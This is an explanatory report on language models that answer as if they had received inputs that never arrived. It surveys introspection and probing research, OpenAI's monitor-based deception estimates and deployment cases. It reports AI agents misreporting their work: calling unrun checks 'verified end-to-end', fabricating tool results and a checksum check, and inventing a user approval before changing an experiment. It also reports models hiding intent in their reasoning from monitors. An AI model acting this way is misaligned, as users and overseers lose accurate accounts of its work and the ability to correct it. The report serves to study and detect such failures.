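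The one-sentence documents either stated the answer or were about something else. The seventeen pages of the contract are relevant, but without clause 8.2 they don't contain the notice period. If the trace records only that a relevant document was present, a model that invents a thirty-day notice period may sincerely attribute it to the contract.

### Words put in a model's mouth

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic had earlier found a similar dependence in the company's Claude models. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Lindsey showed a model a sentence, asked it to reply with the first word that came to mind, and forced the reply to be a random word, such as "bread". When Lindsey then asked whether the model had meant to say that, models typically called it an accident.

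Lindsey then repeated the test, but added a pattern of activations that represents bread while the model processed the original sentence. Claude Opus 4.1 accepted the word as its own more often and made up reasons for having thought of it. Lindsey also added the pattern for an unrelated word, as a control for the disturbance itself. Adding the pattern for bread only after the forced reply had no similar effect, so the model's answer depended on whether the idea seemed to have been there beforehand.

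The model evidently checks its earlier activations rather than only rereading the conversation and judging whether "bread" fits, and someone who changes those activations can change its account of what it intended. Afendulev and colleagues cite this as a close precedent for their own work. One weakness of Lindsey's method is that the added pattern may put the model into a state that never arises in ordinary use. Afendulev and colleagues' transplants avoid this by using activations from a normal conversation.

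Lindsey also told models that he might plant a "thought" in their activations and asked whether they noticed one. At the best settings, Opus 4.1 detected and correctly named the planted concept in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials where nothing had been planted, it never claimed to detect one. Models that claim to have received every input show the opposite pattern. When Opus 4.1 claims to detect a concept, that is strong evidence that one was planted, but a denial is only weak evidence that nothing was planted, because the model misses most planted concepts.

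Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, reproduced the detection results in large open models. These models could detect that something unusual had happened even when they couldn't reliably identify the planted concept, and they tended to fill in a common, concrete one instead. If the same holds for missing inputs, a model's statement that something is wrong may deserve more trust than its account of what is wrong.

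Models may also be able to detect more than they normally report. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, detection improved by about 50% when researchers removed the internal directions associated with refusing requests, and by about 75% when they added a specially trained pattern. The ability came from the later stages of training, which turn a text predictor into an assistant, so developers may be able to strengthen it.

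G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found that models recognise their own text in two separate ways. A model's next-token predictions were much more concentrated when it continued its own reply than when it continued another model's reply to the same question. When asked directly, models could also report that someone else had written part of their reply, but this report used a different mechanism, which became active only just before the model answered. So even when a model's behaviour reflects where text came from, its report may not draw on the same information.

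### Probes for context and memory

Other researchers have trained probes to determine whether a model took a fact from its context or from parametric knowledge. In *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026) built a dataset called AttriWiki in which only one of these sources should be available for each answer. They first checked whether a model could recall a name from Wikipedia without the passage that contained it. They removed the name from the passage if the model could recall it, so that the model had to rely on memory, and otherwise left it in for the model to read.

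Probes trained on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters told the two cases apart with scores of up to 0.96 out of 1. Classifiers that used only the text of the passages scored about 0.65 to 0.67. The two cases were easiest to separate in the middle and upper layers.

The probes might have detected whether a name was familiar rather than where it came from, because the model knew every name it remembered and none of the names it read. But the probes also did well, without further training, on a dataset where the context contradicted something the model knew, which is harder to explain by familiarity.

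AttriWiki has no category for guesses. The thirty-day notice period is in neither the context nor any fact the model has learned about this contract. A probe with only two outputs, context and memory, would probably label it as memory. That label would be useful to the user, but Brink and colleagues designed their examples around names that models either knew or could read.

Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Attribution Blind Spot*, studied a harder case, in which a passage repeats something the model may have learned in training. An answer that came from memory can then look as if it came from the passage. They compared activations with and without a passage, and trained a classifier to tell passages in the training data from passages outside it. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the classifier scored 0.71 to 0.95 across nine models. Methods based on the probability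 the model assigned to the text scored 0.55 to 0.60.

The classifier does not determine where any particular answer came from, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge. It may not even detect training data. The researchers took the "seen" passages from Wikipedia before March 2017 and the "unseen" ones from after February 2018. The models came out in 2024, so they had probably trained on many of the newer passages too. In that case, the classifier may have learned to separate older articles from newer ones. The results mostly held up when the researchers matched the two groups by topic, but matching by topic would not remove differences in date. The method also failed on another benchmark, MIMIR.

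Methods that use only a model's inputs and outputs do no better when the context repeats what the model knows. Context attribution methods typically estimate how much each passage contributed by removing passages and measuring how the answer changes. If the model already knows the fact, removing the passage may not change the answer, and the passage then gets a low score even if it fully supports the answer.

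Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, tested four such methods on 1,987 questions about cybersecurity. Each question came with three passages from material they had trained the model on and three from material they had held back. They adapted the methods to label each passage as trained on or held back, so guessing would be right half the time. None of the four methods could distinguish the two kinds of passage by their contribution scores.

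If a contract does provide for thirty days, removing page 8 may leave the model's answer unchanged. The user couldn't tell from this whether the model had read the clause or relied on common practice. The answer would be right either way, but a model that relied on common practice might also answer thirty days for the next contract, which provides for ninety.

### When a signal is readable but unused

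A probe is a separate classifier that researchers train on examples with known labels. The model's later layers may not extract the same information. Suppose that **h** is a model's list of activations, that a probe computes **w** · **h**, and that the model's reply depends only on **r** · **h**, where **w** and **r** are lists of weights. If **w** and **r** are perpendicular (**w** · **r** = 0), adding a multiple of **w** to the activations changes the probe's output but not the reply. The probe could therefore be right every time even if the reply carried none of the information.

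In the transplant experiments, the caches of two conversations differed in many ways besides the fitted directions. Afendulev and colleagues found a control set of other directions that accounted for about as much of the difference as the fitted ones. When they copied the whole cache of the question and answer but held this control set fixed, 94.7% to 100% of reports still changed. Much of the difference between the two conversations therefore had almost no influence on the report, although a researcher could have read it from the cache.

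Similarly, G. and Lindsey could easily read from a model's activations how spread out its predictions were, but pushing the activations along that pattern barely changed the predictions. Altering a separate representation of how surprising the latest token was did have an effect. Hong and Quan conclude only that models register a black image. They cite other work in which probes could read the right answer from a model's activations during many of its errors, although altering those activations had no effect.

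A successful probe therefore disproves premise 2 for the cases it covers. It doesn't show whether anything downstream uses the difference, and neither do the recordings from monkeys' visual cortex. If a probe fails, there may still be a difference, because the information may take a form that the probe can't detect.

Training may explain why models leave such a signal unused. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* points out that standard training rewards a model for giving the right answer to questions about images. A model that ignores the image does worse than the best possible model by

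*H*(answer | question) − *H*(answer | question, image)

where *H* is the remaining uncertainty about the answer. If the question nearly gives the answer away, this difference is close to zero, and training has little reason to favour a model that looks. Standard training also includes no questions with a missing image, so nothing the model does in that situation affects its score. The paper proposes that the model then behaves as if it had the most likely image for the question. This is an assumption, but it would explain why the inventions are so plausible.

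If so, training on missing images should teach models to use what they already register. The same paper's models did stop mistaking blank images for real ones after such training, even though it left their vision encoders unchanged. But when Hong and Quan trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to avoid its responses to black images, its rate of invented answers rose from 45.8% to 99.7%. They suggest that the model memorised the preferred responses without learning to use the image. However, they had used the faulty rule from the earlier versions of their paper to choose which responses the model should avoid. In their main test, nearly two-thirds of the model's responses that this rule flagged were refusals, so the training probably penalised refusals when it was meant to encourage them.

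## Records from deployed systems

In ordinary use, files and tool results go missing by accident, and usually nobody counts how often a model answers as if it had received them. The best-known figures on deception in real use come from OpenAI, which estimated in December 2025 that GPT-5.1 deceived ChatGPT users in 7.7% of its answers and GPT-5.2 in 1.6%.

### OpenAI's estimate for ChatGPT

The answers came from tests in which some ChatGPT users received a model before its release. A second language model, the monitor, read the reasoning that the first had written before answering. If the first model writes in its reasoning that a search returned nothing, then cites search results in its answer, the answer is deceptive by OpenAI's definition. The monitor can catch this mismatch, which is invisible to a user who sees only the answer.

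The figure combines several kinds of deception, including lying about which tools ran or what they returned, making up facts or citations, sounding more certain than the reasoning justified, gaming a task's scoring, and claiming to work in the background when no work was happening. Only the first is close to a false report about what the model received, and OpenAI didn't publish separate figures for each category.

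Even a separate figure for that category would not give *f*, the rate of false claims when an input is missing. If 1% of requests lack an input they depend on, a model that claimed to have the input every time would add only one percentage point to the total. A figure of 1.6% is therefore compatible with any *f* from 0% to 100%.

The monitor may also miss the cases that matter here. If a model fills in a missing page and treats it as real, its reasoning will refer to that page too, so the reasoning and the answer will agree. This may partly explain why GPT-5.2 looked much better than GPT-5.1 in ChatGPT traffic but did worse when OpenAI removed charts from questions. GPT-5.2 also did worse on impossible coding tasks, where the deception rate rose from 17.6% to 25.6%. In some of these, the task didn't match the code provided, and GPT-5.2 tended to write the entire missing codebase itself. OpenAI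 calls this arguably benign because the model made a good-faith attempt.

In April 2026, OpenAI added results on how well a monitor can read GPT-5.2's reasoning. Monitors that saw the reasoning did much better than those that saw only actions and final answers, but they missed cases where the model reasoned that it should ignore a hint and still chose wrong answers more often. They also raised false alarms when the model used a hint in its reasoning but a grader found no effect on the answer.

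OpenAI gives no error rate for the deception estimate itself. If the monitor wrongly flagged one honest answer in 100, false alarms would account for about one percentage point of GPT-5.2's 1.6%. The fall from 7.7% is more trustworthy than either number because, if false alarms were equally common for both models, they could explain at most 1.6 percentage points of the 7.7%.

Estimates of this kind may become less reliable, because GPT-6 Astra is, according to OpenAI, less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its reasoning. Punishing models for bad reasoning is a poor remedy, since OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* reports that this leads them to hide their intent. Asking a follow-up question and monitoring the reasoning it produces is more promising, and OpenAI found that this can help. For example, if a model is asked whether it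 has page 8 and says yes, its reasoning may be more informative than its answer.

A later OpenAI project does track deceiving users about tool use as a separate category. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations, had an unreleased model write the next answer, and used the results to forecast how often it would misbehave after release. For technical reasons, they had to leave out every conversation with a file attachment, so their data can't show what happens when part of an attached contract goes missing.

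Williams and colleagues made their largest error in predicting how often GPT-5.4 would engage in "calculator hacking", a kind of cheating. They predicted 1.7 times per 100,000 turns, but the actual rate was 35.2. They attribute most of the error to differences between the simulated environment and the real one. False claims about tool results could be hard to forecast for the same reason, since they depend on how real tools fail.

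### Claims of work in Anthropic's own sessions

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are two configurations of one model, describes individual cases. Anthropic took a sample of 886 everyday uses of a nearly final version and had Claude pick out clear mistakes and group them. Three of the groups bear on what the model had seen or done:

| Problem | Uses out of 886 | Share |
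|---|---|---|
| Stated an unverified guess as fact | 41 | 4.6% |
| Reported work as done or verified when it wasn't | 16 | 1.8% |
| Invented key details it had never observed | 3 | 0.3% |

In one session, a user asked Claude to rebuild a revenue report. Claude ran several checks, such as whether the report's parts were connected correctly, but it never ran the report itself, although it was supposed to. It then told the user the work was "verified end-to-end". The user immediately ran the report and got an error.

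In another case, Claude was looking for security flaws in a feature that stores passwords and access keys. It suspected that two keys with the same name could be confused and opened a test session to check. It did nothing in that session, but it wrote in its findings that the choice of key was "indeterminate", so one customer's requests might use another customer's key. When the user asked for proof, Claude looked up the test session and found no events in it. Claude then conceded that "indeterminate" implied an observation when "we never looked". The retraction was reliable because Claude based it on the session's record, which anyone could have checked, rather than on its memory.

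A third case is closer to ignoring a gap than to filling one. While monitoring a software release, Claude reported "no error signal at all". It had searched for only one type of error, while about 77,000 errors of another type accumulated under a different name. The search result was accurate, but Claude treated it as if it covered everything that could go wrong.

Anthropic also automatically monitors most of the model's internal traffic. Through this monitoring, it found a case in which Mythos 5 failed to find a software package's checksum, a code for confirming that a file is intact, and made up a successful check. In another case, the model invented a user message approving a change to an experiment, then made the change. Security-relevant fabrications appeared in fewer than 0.01% of the monitored outputs. This rate is not directly comparable to the much higher rate of three in 886, because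 one use of the model can contain hundreds of outputs and the monitoring figure covers only that kind of fabrication.

Both rates are low partly because most requests have nothing missing. The same card reports a test of 500 prompts that refer to something absent, such as a missing attachment or an earlier conversation that never took place. Mythos 5 invented the missing material in about 18% of them, compared with about 9% for Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic links this to a general tendency to attempt an answer, which also helped the model get more factual questions right. Anthropic's analysis of the model's activations suggests that in some of these cases the model internally represented that it was making the material up.

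Models can also fail to report something they did receive. Anthropic gave Claude models problems on its internal systems and let the answers leak to them. Mythos 5 failed to mention the leaks in about 25% of cases, even when the instructions asked it to report them. When asked directly in a follow-up message, Claude models admitted seeing the leaked material in the vast majority of cases. This is encouraging for direct questions, but the models only had to acknowledge something in their context, which is easier than noticing that something is missing.

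### Tool calls that never came back

Users have described a more mechanical failure in Claude Code. Their accounts are leads and can't establish how common it is, because people post about failures and seldom about sessions that went well. *Why does Claude Code's Opus 4.8 fabricate tool results?* (2026) summarises the main complaint, issue 63538 on the product's public tracker:

1. The model requests several tool calls at once.
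2. One of them fails, or the software stops the batch, and the software cancels the others.
3. The cancelled calls return nothing, or only a notice reading "Cancelled".
4. Claude Opus 4.8 sometimes writes out the results it expected and continues as if the calls had succeeded.

In the reported case, the model also made up an instruction from the user. Anthropic's own monitoring caught Mythos 5 doing much the same thing, which makes the complaint more believable.

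In *Two unrelated Claude Code Opus 4.8 failures hit the same week*, Yurukusa (2026), a developer who sells a handbook on such failures, retells a complaint about a flight search. The model quoted $891 per person before the search had returned anything, and the real price was about $645. The post calls the invented price roughly double the real one, although it was only about 38% higher, so the post's other details also deserve some caution. Stronger evidence comes from a user who opened the raw transcript of a session and found no tool call where the model claimed to have made one.

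Anthropic does not seem to have answered these complaints publicly by mid-June 2026. The Prompt Shelf, an anonymous website, wrote in June that the company had acknowledged other faults in Opus 4.8 but not this one. Yurukusa found no announcement of a fix as of 12 June. Some users reported that going back to Opus 4.7 helped, but nobody seems to have tested this under controlled conditions.

*Your Agent Lied About Running the Code*, by Wu Long, describes a complaint about another agent, OpenClaw, in which the tool returned "python: command not found" and the model still reported column names and row counts from a script that had never run. If the account is accurate, a model can fill in a gap even when an explicit error message marks it more clearly than an empty result would.

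Sometimes a software fault misleads the model before it gives a false report. In *Antigravity bug* (2026), a user of Google's coding tool reports that its "Accept all" button could finish without saving any files, and that the agent then described test results for code that didn't exist. The agent later said it had been in a "simulated success loop", but this is another report from the same model and is no better supported than the test results were.

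### When an invented result enters the summary

*Compaction as Epistemic Failure* (2026) reports that Claude Code sometimes stopped a command that had run too long, and the session summary then wrongly listed the partial output as a confirmed result. Later sessions started from that summary, so Claude Code treated the result as established.

*Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) traced the failures of agents that worked from such summaries. It excluded nine runs of a task that no method could solve, leaving 35 failed runs. In 29 of them, the agent caused the failure by acting on a specific entry in the summary. Of these 29 entries, 22 had no support in any tool output, three contradicted what the tools had returned, and four were supported.

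Failed runs alone can't show how dangerous unsupported entries are, because successful runs may contain many of them too. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) also notes that a task may fail after compaction for an unrelated reason. The figures do show that an agent can act on an inference as readily as on a recorded fact once both are in the same summary.

### Words invented during pauses

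Speech recognition has a longer record of the same problem. *Careless Whisper*, a 2024 study by Allison Koenecke and colleagues, tested OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper on recordings of people with and without aphasia, a disorder that impairs language. About 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said, and 38% of these inventions were harmful in some way, for example because they described violence. Whisper invented text more often for speakers who took longer pauses.

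A transcript presents every sentence as speech from the recording, so each invented sentence implicitly reports speech that the recogniser never received. Koenecke and colleagues could identify these inventions only by comparing the transcripts with the recordings. They tested a 2023 version of Whisper, so their 1% figure shouldn't be applied to current systems. A common remedy since then is to run a speech detector first and cut out the silent stretches, which removes the gaps before the recogniser can fill them.

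### What a log can settle

Language models can have an equivalent of the recording. The software around a model assembles the context for every answer, so it can keep a copy of what it sent, or at least a list of the files, pages and tool results. Nobody then has to ask the model what it received. For the contract with three scanned pages, the software could keep several records:

| Record | What it shows | What it settles |
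|---|---|---|
| Upload | One PDF, twenty pages | The file reached the service |
| Text extraction | No text from pages 7 to 9 | The software lost those pages |
| Context for this answer | Page 6 followed directly by page 10 | The model did not have page 8 when it answered |

The upload record alone would be misleading because it seems to confirm the model's claim that it has all twenty pages. Only the last record directly shows that the claim is false.

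The software has to keep that record for every answer, not once per conversation. Compaction permanently discards material, as *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out, so a model could receive page 8 on the first turn and wrongly claim on the tenth that it still has it.

A log of requests is also weaker evidence of what a model received than a log of results. According to Claude Marketplaces' *This week in Claude*, Claude Code has a setting that records the parameters of tool calls. Such a record could show that the agent requested the whole contract, but not which pages the tool returned.

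The software must write the log itself, in a place the model can't write to. TechNewsWorld describes a system that used markers in the conversation history to signal completed actions. After seeing many of these markers, the model began to write them as ordinary text without running any tools. In the compressed history, the fake markers looked exactly like the real ones.

Even a perfect log doesn't show whether the model used what it received. Suppose the log shows that page 8 was in the context, but the model answers "thirty days" when the page gives a different figure. The user knows that the upload worked and that the error happened later, but not whether the model misread the clause or relied on common practice. The user could test this by changing the figure on page 8 to seventy-five days and asking again. A model that still answers "thirty" isn't relying on the page. A log can also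 list a page as delivered when the scan was too faint to read.

Developers could use logs to measure *f* without withholding anything on purpose. They could select the conversations in which a page failed to arrive and count how often the model claimed to have it. No developer appears to have published such a figure.

### What developers ask of their models

Both companies have written rules that cover these claims. Anthropic's constitution, which describes how the company wants Claude to behave, says Claude should be honest about what it did and didn't do. OpenAI's Model Spec, the corresponding document for its models, says they should not mislead users. Anthropic also says it trains Claude not to invent facts or sources or claim capabilities it doesn't have.

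Anthropic tests how well its models follow the constitution by having one Claude model grade another's behaviour in about 1,000 artificial conversations. Mythos 5 scored best, or statistically tied for best, on all 15 measures, including honesty, although a nearly final version of it wrote up the security test that it never ran.
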